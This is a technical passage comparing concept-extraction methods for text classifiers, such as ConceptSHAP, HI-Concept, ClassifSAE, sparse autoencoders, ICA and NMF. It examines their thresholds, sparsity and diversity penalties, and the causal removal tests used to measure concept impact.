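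In their comparison, Le Bail and colleagues chose ConceptSHAP's threshold β separately for each pair of classifier and dataset. They started at 0.3 and lowered it to 0.2 or 0.1 if recovery accuracy on validation texts was too low. They reasoned that a higher threshold makes concepts sparser and more likely to be readable but can discard information the classifier needs. For all methods, they tried to keep recovery accuracy above 80%.

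This rule selects the highest of the three thresholds that passes, even if a lower one would recover many more labels. In two of the 28 pairs, ConceptSHAP's recovery accuracy on the test texts was 81.4% and 82.7%, close to the minimum. A user who wants explanations for nearly all of a classifier's decisions would need a higher minimum, and might get a lower β and less sparse concepts. Under this rule, ConceptSHAP's average results may also mix runs with different thresholds.

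For HI-Concept, Zhao and colleagues set the threshold β to 1/n, where n is the number of concepts. They used ten concepts, so β was 0.1. Le Bail and colleagues followed the same rule with 20 concepts, which gives 0.05. The rule may come from treating the activations as probabilities, since Zhao and colleagues call them "concept probabilities". If n probabilities add up to 1, an equal share is 1/n, and the threshold would remove every concept with a smaller share. But the activations are inner products, which don't have to add up to 1. A hidden state can have an inner product of 0.22 with each of 20 perpendicular concept vectors, more than four times the 0.05 threshold, so all 20 concepts can be active at once.

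The different rules make the two methods harder to compare. Zhao and colleagues ran HI-Concept with a threshold of 0.1 and its ConceptSHAP baseline with a threshold of 0.3. HI-Concept had the higher recovery accuracy on five of their six combinations of classifier and dataset. HI-Concept's extra loss terms may explain this, but a lower threshold also lets more information through, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

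### How demanding a threshold is

Random directions provide a lower reference point for β. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their inner product averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.036 for BERT's 768-dimensional hidden state.

On this scale, β = 0.3 is more than eight standard deviations above zero, so a random direction would practically never reach it. The chance is below one in ten million at β = 0.2, about 0.3% at β = 0.1 and about 8% at β = 0.05. With 2,048 dimensions, as in Pythia-1B, the chance at β = 0.05 falls to about 1%, so the same threshold is stricter in a larger model. The 1/n rule doesn't account for the number of dimensions, and it becomes much more lenient as a user asks for more concepts. With 100 concepts, β is 0.01, and about 39% of random directions in BERT would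 exceed it.

Fine-tuning moves the hidden states of texts with the same label closer together, and the coherence term pulls each concept vector towards a group of training examples, so their directions aren't random. Among their animal concepts, Yeh and colleagues displayed only those whose closest image patches had an average product above 0.8 with the concept vector. A threshold of 0.3 is thus far above chance but far below the products of a concept's best examples. With β = 0.05, Le Bail and colleagues found that the average HI-Concept concept was active on between 39% and 62% of texts, depending on the classifier. Random directions would be active on 8% or less, so a threshold just above the theoretical noise level excludes far fewer real texts than it would if directions were random.

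### The L1 penalty

Sparse autoencoders don't need a threshold on inner products. As Le Bail and colleagues recount, the original design added a penalty on the sum of the activations' absolute values, known as the L1 norm, so that training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_j|,

where a larger λ gives sparser activations. With this penalty, the training procedure decides which activations are worth their cost in each text. The user can set λ but not the number of active features, which has to be measured afterwards.

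The penalty also lowers the activations that remain, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose the concept vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another, and activations can't be negative. The value of z_j that minimises the loss is then h · c_j − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, the products from the basketball story become 0.32, 0.17, 0.05 and 0. A threshold of 0.1 without rescaling would also remove only the last concept, but would leave the others at 0.42, 0.27 and 0.15.

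Shrinkage occurs because the squared error hardly changes near its minimum, while the penalty falls at a constant rate as an activation gets smaller. A slight reduction from that minimum therefore always lowers the total, so every active concept in ĥ is too weak. In the example, shrinkage adds 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 to the squared error, while leaving out the fourth concept adds only 0.0016.

An autoencoder could also reduce the L1 penalty without becoming sparser. If it halves every activation and doubles the length of every concept vector, ĥ stays the same and the penalty falls by half. Le Bail and colleagues prevent this by keeping the concept vectors in their autoencoders at a fixed length.

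### A fixed number of active features

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, an activation function that keeps the K largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, TopK leaves the basketball story's two largest values, 0.42 and 0.27, unchanged. It therefore avoids shrinkage, and the user chooses the number of active features directly. According to Le Bail and colleagues, TopK also gives a better reconstruction at the same sparsity and leaves fewer features permanently inactive.

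The disadvantage of a fixed K is that every text gets the same number of features, however simple or complicated it is. A story with products of 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01 has one clear concept, but K = 2 also keeps the 0.05. Le Bail and colleagues mention later variants that allow more features for inputs that are harder to reconstruct.

They set K to 10 themselves, so ten of the 4,096 features in Pythia-1B's autoencoder are active on each text. But they present only 20 of the 4,096 as concepts, and they set the rest to zero when they measure recovery accuracy. A text's ten active features may include several of the 20 or none, so TopK no longer fixes the number of concepts in the explanation. If none of the 20 is active, the decoder returns its constant term as ĥ, and the text gets the label ψ assigns to that constant.

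TopK doesn't limit how many texts a concept can be active on. The same ten features could be the largest on every text. Le Bail and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their TopK autoencoders, where some features were active on a very large part of the dataset and tended to be active together. They attribute this to the small datasets. Training used 10 million hidden states, one per text, so the autoencoder saw each AG News story about 83 times and each tweet in the Offensive dataset about 830 times. They suggest that with so much repetition, some features become active on many texts because this improves the reconstruction.

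### A penalty on common concepts

ClassifSAE keeps TopK and adds a penalty on features that are active too often. The user chooses a maximum activation rate γ. For a batch of B texts, the method computes T = γB, rounded down, and finds the T texts on which each feature is strongest. It then adds up the feature's activations on all the other texts:

L_sparse = Σ_j Σ_{i ∉ I_j} |z_j(x_i)|,

where I_j is the set of T texts with the strongest activations of feature j. Le Bail and colleagues used γ = 0.1 and batches of 500, so T is 50. A feature that is active on 40 texts in the batch costs nothing. If a feature is active on 80 texts, and its 30 weakest activations are 0.2 each, it adds 6 to the penalty. The penalty has a weight of 0.01 in the full loss, but it is a sum over thousands of features and hundreds of texts, so it can still be substantial.

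Unlike the ordinary L1 penalty, this one doesn't shrink a feature's 50 strongest activations. It also doesn't discourage rare features, since the penalty is zero for any feature within the limit.

Le Bail and colleagues chose a penalty over the simpler method of setting all but the 50 strongest activations in a batch to zero, because the composition of a batch is random. A concept that is active on exactly 10% of all texts will appear in more than 50 texts in nearly half of the batches, and a strict limit would delete some of its correct activations each time. The penalty doesn't guarantee that a concept stays within the limit, but the average rates in their results are all close to 10%.

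The limit also affects which kinds of concept can emerge. The four AG News topics are equally common, so a concept for sport in general would be active on about 125 texts in a batch of 500, and the penalty would apply to 75 of them. A concept that repeated the label "positive" on IMDB would be active on about 250. Concepts for subtopics are active on fewer texts, so they incur a much smaller penalty. In GPT-J, for example, ClassifSAE found separate concepts for technology companies and for spam and cybersecurity, both within the AG News topic Sci/Tech.

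Narrow concepts are more informative than the label, but the classifier may not represent them separately. Near its output, a film-review classifier may represent little more than one overall judgement, and a faithful account of that layer would then contain one concept that is active on half of the reviews. A 10% limit penalises such a concept whether or not the classifier uses it. If the penalty splits one broad direction into several narrow ones, the split is due to γ rather than the classifier.

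Le Bail and colleagues found that many activations are small but not zero, because of noise or side effects of the autoencoder. To judge a concept's readability, they therefore collect only the texts that activate it above a cutoff. They choose the cutoff by dividing the concept's activations into a low group and a high group, so that the values within each group are as similar as possible, and count only the high group as active. A concept can still contribute to the reconstruction of a text in the low group, although that text isn't used to define the concept's meaning.

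### Dead features

Too much sparsity can also produce dead features, which stop being active on any input after some point in training. TopK makes it hard for a dead feature to recover, because a feature that is never among the K largest always has an activation of zero, so the reconstruction error has no gradient that could change it. An ordinary L1 penalty can also produce dead features, since it penalizes every activation, including those of a feature that is useful on only a few texts.

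Dead features waste capacity. If 1,000 of Pythia-1B's 4,096 features are dead, the autoencoder has only 3,096 left to represent every story. Le Bail and colleagues try to prevent this with an auxiliary loss based on the ghost grads method. The loss gives dead features a gradient by training them to predict the part of h that the active features fail to reconstruct.

In ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept, a concept vector whose products all fall below β gets no gradient from the predictions, but the coherence term still pulls it towards its nearest training examples, where its products may rise above the threshold.

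Even so, some concepts end up unused, especially when the user asks for too many. Zhao and colleagues give the example of requesting 200 concepts for film reviews with two labels. After training, they measure each concept's impact, which is the change in the predicted probabilities when its activation is set to zero, and remove every concept whose impact is close to zero. This removes concepts that are never active and concepts that are often active but have no effect on the output. They report that recovery accuracy was the same or better afterwards.

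Removing unused concepts does not repair a failed training run. When Zhao and colleagues requested 50 and 100 concepts from BERT on AG News, the model failed to learn. They write that the other settings were unchanged, which could mean β stayed at 0.1 or followed the 1/n rule down to 0.02 and 0.01, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the threshold contributed to the failure.

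## Coherence and diversity penalties on the concept vectors

A threshold limits how often a concept is active but doesn't determine the direction of its vector. Many sets of vectors can give the reconstruction network g enough information to recover the labels, and some are much easier to interpret than others. ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept add two terms to the loss to select among these sets. The coherence term pulls each concept vector towards actual texts, and the diversity term pushes the vectors apart.

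### The two terms and their weights

Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible, along with the log-probability of the right label:

R = λ₁ · (1 / mK) Σ_k Σ_{h ∈ T_k} h · c_k − λ₂ · (1 / m(m−1)) Σ_{j≠k} c_j · c_k.

T_k is the set of K hidden states closest to concept vector c_k. The coherence term, weighted by λ₁, is the average dot product between a concept vector and the hidden states in its T_k. The diversity term, weighted by λ₂, is the average dot product between two different concept vectors, and it is subtracted as a penalty. All the vectors have length one, so both averages lie between −1 and 1.

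Yeh and colleagues, who introduced ConceptSHAP, set the coherence and diversity weights both to 0.1 for film reviews and for their artificial images of shapes. For photographs of animals they raised both to 10, because training was harder with a deeper network. Zhao and colleagues recommend 0.1 for coherence (λ₁) and 0.5 for diversity (λ₂), and they gave their ConceptSHAP baseline the same weights, as did Le Bail and colleagues. In both comparisons, ConceptSHAP therefore ran with five times the diversity weight that Yeh and colleagues chose for text. Yeh and colleagues found that results on the shapes hardly changed when either weight varied between 0.05 and 0.3, a range that does not include 0.5.

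When Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of their loss, they removed the coherence and diversity terms together, so the experiment can't show what either contributes alone. We can work out some of this from the formulas.

### Mixed concepts

Suppose a news classifier has perpendicular directions t for tennis and o for oil prices. An extraction method could find t and o, or the mixtures (t + o)/√2 and (t − o)/√2. The mixtures are also perpendicular, so the diversity term is 0 in both cases. Before any rescaling, a tennis story that points along t has activations of 0.71 and 0.71 on the mixtures, while an oil story that points along o has 0.71 and 0. The reconstruction network can still separate the stories using these activations, so recovery accuracy doesn't fall. But a reader who looks up the first mixture will find both tennis and oil stories.

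The coherence term does distinguish the two solutions, because the closest stories have a product of 1 with the original directions and only 0.71 with the mixtures. Yeh and colleagues saw this kind of mixing in their shapes experiment, where one of the five directions from principal component analysis had two different shapes in all ten of its nearest images.

If a concept's K neighbours stay the same, the best vector for the coherence term points towards their average. This resembles k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each example to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its examples. But each example in k-means belongs to only one centre, whereas two concept vectors can have exactly the same neighbours.

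A high average also doesn't guarantee varied neighbours. Yeh and colleagues list the phrase "wasting my time with a comment but this movie" twice for their harshest film-review concept. Consecutive ten-word windows share nine words, so one passage can supply several neighbours. For the photographs, they avoided such repetition by displaying only the closest patch from each image.

The original reason for the coherence term was that a concept should occur in a particular part of an input, such as the head of an animal. That reason doesn't apply when one vector represents a whole text. The term then rewards only the closeness of K texts to the concept vector, and those texts may be close to it because they share a label.

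### How many neighbours

Yeh and colleagues set K to half the average class size. When training in batches, this becomes

K = (batch size × average class share) / 2.

With a batch of 128 and four equally common labels, K is 128 × ¼ ÷ 2 = 16. With two labels it is 32, and with three it is about 21. The average share is one divided by the number of labels, so K stays the same even when the labels are imbalanced. If only 10% of tweets have one label, a batch contains about 13 of them, and with K = 32, about 19 of the neighbours for that label's concept must have a different label.

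Zhao and colleagues instead set K to 32, a quarter of the batch, for every dataset, and Le Bail and colleagues also used 32 throughout. On AG News this is twice what the original rule gives and equals the expected number of stories from a whole topic. If 2% of the stories are about tennis, a batch contains about three of them, so about 29 of the tennis concept's 32 neighbours are other stories, and the coherence term pulls the vector towards sport in general. Even with K = 16, about 13 of the neighbours would not be about tennis. ClassifSAE's loss suits narrow concepts better than the coherence term does, because it limits activation rates to 10%, or about 13 texts in a batch of 128.

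Yeh and colleagues' film-review classifier is different because each window has its own vector. A batch of 128 reviews of average length contains about 28,800 windows. If K counts windows, as their formula suggests, 32 neighbours are only about 0.1% of the batch, so a concept can be very specific.

### The cost of finding neighbours

Le Bail and colleagues write that the coherence term makes ConceptSHAP computationally demanding because it requires a distance between every concept and every training example. For 20 concepts and the 120,000 AG News stories, with 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, each search takes about 4.9 billion multiplications, so repeating it after every update would be slow. A search within a batch of 128 stories takes only about 5.2 million, and the method has to compute the same products anyway to obtain the activations.

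Running the language model's later layers takes far more computation than comparing its hidden states with the concepts. With Pythia-1B and 20 concepts, the comparison takes about 41,000 multiplications per text, while passing one vector through the model's last block takes about 50 million. Le Bail and colleagues also attribute ConceptSHAP's longer training time to the later layers. On AG News with Pythia-1B, ConceptSHAP took 23 minutes 39 seconds to train, while ClassifSAE, which doesn't run those layers during training, took 5 minutes 1 second.

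Zhao and colleagues' timings also suggest that the comparisons themselves take little time. On AG News with BERT, k-means took about 16 seconds and ConceptSHAP about 1,750, even though k-means also compares every text with every centre. However, k-means may have needed fewer passes through the data than ConceptSHAP's 100.

### The lower limit of the diversity term

The coherence term is the same function for every concept, so if one direction has closer neighbours than all others, 20 copies of a vector pointing in that direction would maximise the term. The log-probability term counteracts this only while the copies leave out information that g needs to predict the labels. The diversity term is meant to prevent copies, but its formula allows many of them.

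The following limit is not in the papers on ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept, but it follows from their formula. Add up the m concept vectors and take the squared length of the sum. Each vector contributes 1 from its product with itself, and the remaining products are the ones in the diversity term:

‖c₁ + … + c_m‖² = m + Σ_{j≠k} c_j · c_k.

A squared length can't be negative, so the sum on the right is at least −m. Dividing by the m(m−1) ordered pairs gives

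mean product ≥ −1/(m−1).

The mean equals this limit whenever the vectors add up to zero. The limit is −1/3 for four concepts, −0.11 for ten and −0.05 for 20. The diversity term therefore depends only on the length of the vectors' sum and does not show whether any two particular vectors are alike.

The four vectors c, c, −c and −c form six pairs, two with a product of 1 and four with a product of −1, so the mean product is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. This is the lowest possible value, even though the set contains two duplicates and all four vectors lie on one line.

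Such a set can even be optimal for the whole ConceptSHAP loss. Suppose a film-review classifier maps all favourable reviews to c and all unfavourable ones to −c. Every concept then coincides with its neighbours, the diversity term is at its minimum, and g can recover every label, so four distinct concepts could not achieve a lower loss.

Yeh and colleagues found two negative and two positive concepts in the real hidden states of a film-review classifier. The two concepts in each pair have different nearest phrases, so their vectors aren't exact copies. The paper doesn't report the dot products between the vectors.

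### Duplicates that survive training

Yeh and colleagues trained 70 concepts for the animal photographs with the diversity term. They then removed one vector from each pair with a dot product above 0.95, which means an angle of less than about 18 degrees. This left 53 concepts, so almost a quarter of the original 70 were near-duplicates.

Two features of the loss help explain this. First, the diversity penalty pushes two vectors apart more weakly as they get closer, because their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which barely changes near zero degrees. At 18 degrees, the push is only 31% as strong as at a right angle, and between exact copies it disappears. Second, the coherence term pulls two nearby vectors towards largely the same neighbours.

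The other is that a single duplicate matters less as the number of concepts grows. Suppose two vectors coincide and are perpendicular to all the others. Moving one of them to a new perpendicular direction improves the diversity part of the loss by 2λ₂/(m(m−1)). If the neighbours there are less close by δ on average, the coherence part gets worse by λ₁δ/m. The move therefore pays off only if

δ < 2λ₂ / (λ₁(m−1)).

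With equal weights, the limit on δ is 0.67 for four concepts but 0.03 for 70. In the animal experiment, a duplicate could therefore score better on these two terms than a new concept whose neighbours were only slightly less close. With 20 concepts and weights of 0.1 and 0.5, the limit is 0.53, so Le Bail and colleagues' settings discourage an isolated duplicate much more strongly. This calculation leaves out the log-probability term, which also favours a new concept if it helps to recover labels.

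Signs of duplication also appear in text. Zhao and colleagues printed the keywords of two of the ten concepts ConceptSHAP found in BERT on AG News. The lists have 19 and 18 words and share ten: "one", "two", "new", "first", "world", "last", "b", "tuesday", "Australia" and "red". The two HI-Concept lists printed beside them share no words. This is weak evidence about how often ConceptSHAP produces duplicate concepts, because most of the shared words are common ones and the comparison covers only the concepts that Zhao and colleagues chose to show.

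Removing duplicates afterwards is simple, but the result can depend on the order of removal. Suppose vectors A and B have a product of 0.96, as do B and C, while A and C have a product of 0.85. Removing B leaves two concepts, whereas removing A and C leaves one. The reconstruction network must also learn to work with fewer activations. Yeh and colleagues rightly removed the duplicates before calculating ConceptSHAP scores, because two copies of one concept would otherwise split its score.

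HI-Concept's filter for unused concepts doesn't replace this step. If g builds the same ĥ whether one or both copies of a concept are active, setting either copy to zero leaves ĥ unchanged. Both copies then have zero impact, so the filter would discard the concept altogether.

### Squared penalties and opposite concepts

Squaring each product before averaging is one way to prevent duplicates, because positive products then can't cancel against negative ones. Using absolute values has the same effect. The table compares the published diversity term with a squared penalty and with one that squares only positive products and ignores the rest. The vector d is perpendicular to c, and lower values are better.

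| Four concept vectors | Published term | Squared | Squared, positive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, c, c, c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c, c, −c, −c | −0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| c, −c, d, −d | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| four at right angles | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The published term gives the second and third rows the same value, although the third contains four different concepts. It also scores both rows better than four vectors at right angles to each other. The squared penalty detects the duplicates, but it also counts −c as a copy of c.

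A strict squared penalty, which forces concept vectors to be at right angles, would make the blame concept a poorer match for its own examples. Praise and blame need separate vectors because the threshold removes negative products. Suppose the harsh reviews have a product of −0.8 with the praise vector. A blame vector at right angles to praise can have a product of at most 0.6 with those reviews, while an unconstrained one can reach 1.

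Penalising only positive products avoids this, but it still penalises accurate vectors for related concepts. Tennis and football stories, for example, both lie near a classifier's general direction for sport, so accurate vectors for them will have a positive product. A penalty that starts at a high value, such as the 0.95 that Yeh and colleagues used for removal, would affect near-copies but not related concepts.

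### Different vectors, different activations and different meanings

Concepts can be active on exactly the same texts even if their vectors are all at right angles. Suppose all sports stories point along a direction s, and t is perpendicular to it. The vectors (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2 are at right angles, but both have a dot product of 0.71 with every sports story. At any of the usual thresholds, both concepts are active on all of these stories.

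A text can also activate one of two near-duplicate concepts without activating the other. If two vectors have a product of 0.95 and a text has a product of 0.30 with the first, its product with the second can be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.58, so the second concept may be inactive at β = 0.3 even though the first is active.

Two concepts can activate on different texts and still have the same meaning. For example, one might be active on Reuters stories about oil prices and the other on similar stories from the Associated Press. The two would never be active together, yet a reader might call both "oil prices". Checking for this requires a person to compare the texts, or an automatic measure of what they mean.

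ClassifSAE does not penalise similar concept vectors. Its limit on activation rates can't rule out duplicates, since two identical features that stay within the limit incur no penalty. But only ten features can be active on a text, so a duplicate takes the place of one that could improve the reconstruction. Le Bail and colleagues also expect the joint classifier, which receives only a small subset of the features, to encourage less correlated ones.

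Le Bail and colleagues tested for redundancy in Pythia-1B on AG News. They assigned each concept to the topic on which its activation was highest relative to its overall average. For each topic, they then removed the most active 25%, 50%, 70% and 100% of its concepts and measured the change in accuracy. With ClassifSAE, the loss of accuracy grew steadily. With a plain sparse autoencoder, the loss was smaller at first but caught up once all of a topic's concepts were gone. They interpret this as a sign that the plain autoencoder's remaining concepts could stand in for those already removed. The small initial loss could also mean that its most active concepts were not its most influential ones. The test covers only one model and one dataset.

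### Independent and non-negative components

Independent component analysis (ICA) diversifies the activations instead of the vectors, by treating each hidden state as a mixture of independent signals. The version that Le Bail and colleagues used first transforms the data so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then rotates them until their distributions are as far from a bell curve as possible. It does this because a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves are.

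ICA can't return two copies of a concept, because they would be perfectly correlated. The concept vectors it returns can still lie at any angle to one another in the original space. A component can also have negative activations, so praise and blame may end up as opposite ends of one concept.

Independence is a questionable goal for news topics, however. If the four AG News topics are equally common and each story belongs to only one, learning that a story is about sport lowers the chance that it is about business from 25% to 0. Concepts that matched the topics perfectly would therefore not be independent, as ICA requires. ICA also doesn't use the classifier's predictions, so it may separate signals that have no effect on the label.

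COCKATIEL, which Jourdan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses non-negative matrix factorisation. As Le Bail and colleagues describe it, the method factorises the matrix of activations at a layer, and the rank of the factorisation sets the number of concepts. In general, this technique approximates a table of hidden states H, with one row per text, as

H ≈ ZC,

where the rows of C are the concept vectors, Z contains their activations, and no number in either may be negative. Suppose a sports story has the hidden state (4, 0, 1), a business story has (0, 4, 1), and a story about the sale of a football club has (4, 4, 2). Two concepts, (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1), reproduce all three, since the last hidden state is the sum of the others. Because the method can only add concepts together, it can't include something in one concept and subtract it again with another, which tends to produce concepts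 that correspond to separate parts.

The factorisation needs non-negative inputs, so the hidden states must come from a layer without negative entries or be transformed first. It also rules out opposite concept vectors, because the dot product of two non-negative vectors is never negative. Praise and blame must therefore depend at least partly on different entries of the hidden state. If the user asks for too many concepts, some may still be duplicates. With three concepts in the example, the third could be another copy of (4, 0, 1), and dividing the activations between the two copies would not increase the reconstruction error.

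## Causal influence and the effect of removing a concept

High recovery accuracy shows that the concepts together carry enough information to predict the classifier's labels, but not that removing one of them would change its predictions. Researchers test for this effect by setting a concept's activation to zero and measuring how much the predictions change. HI-Concept also trains its concept vectors to make this change larger.

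### Features that accompany a prediction

Zhao and colleagues argue that methods such as ConceptSHAP can't separate the features a classifier uses from features that merely occur alongside them. They give the example of "hot mess", a phrase reviewers use for bad films. Because of it, "hot" often appears in unfavourable reviews, and an extraction method may present "weather" as a reason for a negative label. In their illustration, removing the weather concept leaves the probability of "negative" at 90%, while removing a concept for directing lowers it to 60%.

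A text can produce some features that affect the prediction and others that don't, and both kinds may predict the label well. Zhao and colleagues compare this to ice cream sales, which predict sunburn without causing it because both rise on hot days. A loss that only rewards correct labels does little to favor one kind of feature over the other. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in large pretrained models, which may have learned more accidental correlations.

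### Measuring the effect of a removal

To remove concept j from a text, a researcher sets z_j to zero, leaves the other activations alone, and runs g and ψ again. If ĥ₋ⱼ is the new reconstruction, the concept's impact is

I(c_j) = average over texts of |ψ(ĥ) − ψ(ĥ₋ⱼ)|.

The absolute value matters because a concept may raise the probability of "positive" in some reviews and lower it in others, and the changes would otherwise cancel. The impact of a set is the average impact of its concepts.

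The formula doesn't specify how to combine the changes for different labels. Le Bail and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing "sport" from a story about Olympic basketball has this effect:

| | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
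| After removal | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The changes add up to 1.10, so the total variation distance is 0.55. Averaging them over the four labels would give 0.275. With two labels, the average equals the total variation distance, so impact figures for AG News and IMDB may not be on the same scale.

Two other measures use predicted labels instead of probabilities. The label-flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes when the concept is removed. The accuracy change is the absolute difference between accuracy before and after the removal. Zhao and colleagues calculate this change using recovery accuracy, which compares the predicted labels with the classifier's original ones.

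Suppose removing a concept changes the predicted labels of 40 out of 1,000 reviews, 22 from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. The label-flip rate is 4%, but accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. Probabilities can also change a lot without flipping a label, and a tiny change near 0.5 can flip one. In Le Bail and colleagues' experiments, however, the three measures were highly correlated and ranked the methods in the same order.

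### The HI-Concept objective

HI-Concept's training minimises the sum of four terms:

L = L_rec + L_reg + λ_e L_enc + λ_c L_cau.

The prediction term compares the classifier's probabilities before and after reconstruction, where b runs over the labels:

L_rec = −Σ_b ψ(h)_b log ψ(ĥ)_b.

ConceptSHAP's corresponding term uses only the dataset's label. The term here is smallest when ψ(ĥ) equals ψ(h), so it also penalises changes in confidence. If the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.7 and ĥ raises this to 0.99, the term increases from 0.61 to 1.39 even though the predicted label is the same.

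L_reg contains the coherence and diversity terms. L_enc is the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖²/d, where d is the number of entries in h. The causality loss is

L_cau = −Σ_{j∈S} Σ_x |ψ(ĥ₋ⱼ) − ψ(ĥ)|,

where S is the set of concepts chosen for removal. Because of the minus sign, larger changes in the prediction lower the loss.

Zhao and colleagues set both λ_e and λ_c to 1, except for BERT on IMDB, where they set λ_c to 3. They report that a higher λ_c usually increases impact and lowers recovery accuracy.

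### One training step

Training lasts 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and the causality loss is off for the first 50. Zhao and colleagues found that learning to recover labels and to maximise impact at the same time usually led to low accuracy. When they turn the causality loss on, they freeze g and go on training only the concept vectors. For a batch of 128 news stories, a step in the second half works as follows:

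1. The program computes h, the ten activations (with β = 0.1), ĥ and the label probabilities for each story. These give the prediction term and the squared error.
2. The program chooses some concepts, sets each one's activation to zero, and runs g and ψ again. The differences from step 1 give the causality loss.
3. The program adds up the four terms and adjusts the concept vectors to reduce the total.

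One of the ten concepts is never removed. Zhao and colleagues call it a "context concept" and use it to hold information that g needs to rebuild h. The extra passes in step 2 make training somewhat slower. On AG News with BERT, HI-Concept took about 28% longer to train than ConceptSHAP.

With g frozen, a concept vector can influence the prediction only through its activation. The causality loss can therefore increase a concept's impact by strengthening its activation or by activating it on more texts. A text on which the concept is inactive adds nothing to this impact, because removing the concept replaces 0 with 0 and leaves ĥ unchanged.

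The 2023 preprint describes step 2 in two conflicting ways. It calls random removal the best strategy, but in its account of the experiments, the program removes the concept most similar to the input. Both descriptions remain in the version Zhao and colleagues published. An appendix in each version recommends removing random concepts with a probability of 0.2, and warns that always removing the strongest concept may spread impact very unevenly. Le Bail and colleagues also describe random removal, as does *HI-Concept*, a plain-language summary from AI Singapore, the research programme that funded the work. Random removal is therefore the likelier reading. If the program decides separately whether to remove each of the nine eligible concepts, it removes an average of 1.8 per step, and none in about 13% of steps.

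### Results on BERT

The preprint compares methods on IMDB and AG News with three classifiers: a small six-layer transformer trained from scratch, BERT, and T5, which generates its answer as text. Every method used ten concepts. The table gives the preprint's results for BERT.

| Dataset | Method | Recovery accuracy | Impact | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | PCA | 99.79% | 0.001 | 0.01% |
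| | k-means | 86.83% | 0.028 | 7.15% |
| | ConceptSHAP | 93.46% | 0.025 | 4.44% |
| | HI-Concept | 99.90% | 0.058 | 10.54% |
| IMDB | PCA | 96.68% | 0.002 | 0.02% |
| | k-means | 98.69% | 0.038 | 1.56% |
| | ConceptSHAP | 95.84% | 0.050 | 0.06% |
| | HI-Concept | 94.53% | 0.104 | 9.47% |

HI-Concept roughly doubled ConceptSHAP's impact on both datasets. It also recovered more labels on AG News, but slightly fewer on IMDB. In the published version, its IMDB recovery accuracy is 92.97% and its impact is 0.099. Zhao and colleagues used one random seed for every experiment, so they give no estimate of how much the results vary between runs.

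An average over ten concepts does not show how the impact is distributed among them. On AG News, the most influential ConceptSHAP concept had an impact of 0.134, about the same as the 0.130 of the most influential HI-Concept concept. If the averages cover all ten concepts, the top concept accounts for more than half of the total impact for ConceptSHAP but less than a quarter for HI-Concept. HI-Concept's advantage therefore comes from its other concepts. The average also depends on how many concepts the user requests. When Zhao and colleagues varied the number on AG News, five concepts gave the highest average impact.

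PCA's results are hard to explain, although its high recovery and almost complete lack of impact seem to fit the complaint perfectly. On IMDB, the average accuracy change across the ten components is 0.02%, so removing any one of them can change accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Yet removing all ten would leave a constant ĥ, which could match only about half of the labels. PCA's components are uncorrelated, so it would be surprising if the rest could so easily replace any one of them. In the published data for T5 on AG News, one PCA component recovers 97% of the labels with the other nine set to zero, although one number would hardly be enough to separate four topics. The removal procedure may not have worked as intended for PCA.

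On T5, ConceptSHAP recovered none of the AG News labels, while HI-Concept recovered 99.46%. T5 chooses among 32,128 possible tokens, and Zhao and colleagues group every token except the topic names as "Other". Always answering "Sports" would match about a quarter of the labels, so a score of zero suggests that ConceptSHAP's ĥ did not lead T5 to output any topic name. T5 is therefore a poor test of whether HI-Concept's concepts are more causal than ConceptSHAP's.

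An exception to HI-Concept's lead is the small transformer on AG News, where β-TCVAE, a variational autoencoder, had an impact of 0.049 and HI-Concept had 0.045. The published version adds Llama-7B. On AG News, HI-Concept recovered only 81.52% of Llama-7B's labels, though ConceptSHAP recovered far fewer, at 17.01%.

Zhao and colleagues also used artificial images of shapes to control how strongly irrelevant features correlate with relevant ones. Five shapes determined the labels, and the presence of another five depended on them with a probability that ranged from 0.5 (no correlation) to 0.75. HI-Concept's lead in impact over ConceptSHAP grew from 0.032 to 0.054 as the correlation increased. This fits the complaint, but a more direct test would have counted how often each method found the five relevant shapes instead of the other five. Zhao and colleagues show three example concepts but do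 not report this count.

### Removing one loss term at a time

In an ablation experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained HI-Concept on BERT, leaving out one term each time. They give the dataset as IMDB in the table caption but as AG News in the text, and the figures for the full method match the AG News results exactly.

| Version | Recovery accuracy | Impact | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HI-Concept | 99.90% | 0.058 | 10.54% |
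| No causality loss | 99.92% | 0.029 | 2.95% |
| No squared error | 93.46% | 0.028 | 6.11% |
| No coherence and diversity terms | 95.76% | 0.041 | 6.23% |
| No prediction term | 68.00% | 0.035 | 17.41% |

On this dataset, leaving out the causality loss halves the impact and hardly affects recovery. The squared error seems to account for HI-Concept's better recovery, because without it the method recovers exactly as many labels as ConceptSHAP. Removing the squared error also lowers the impact to 0.028, even though the causality loss is still on.

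The version without the prediction term has the largest accuracy change but gives a different label from BERT on almost a third of the stories. Zhao and colleagues conclude that its results can't be trusted. A large effect on ψ(ĥ) is weak evidence about the classifier if ψ(ĥ) copies it poorly.

### What a removal test assumes

A removal test can support two conclusions: that the classifier uses a concept with high impact, and that it doesn't use a concept with low impact. The reasoning rests on three premises:

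- If the classifier uses a concept, removing the concept changes the output.
- Removing a concept from ĥ has the same effect as removing it from h.
- An activation of zero means that the concept is absent.

### Concepts that can replace each other

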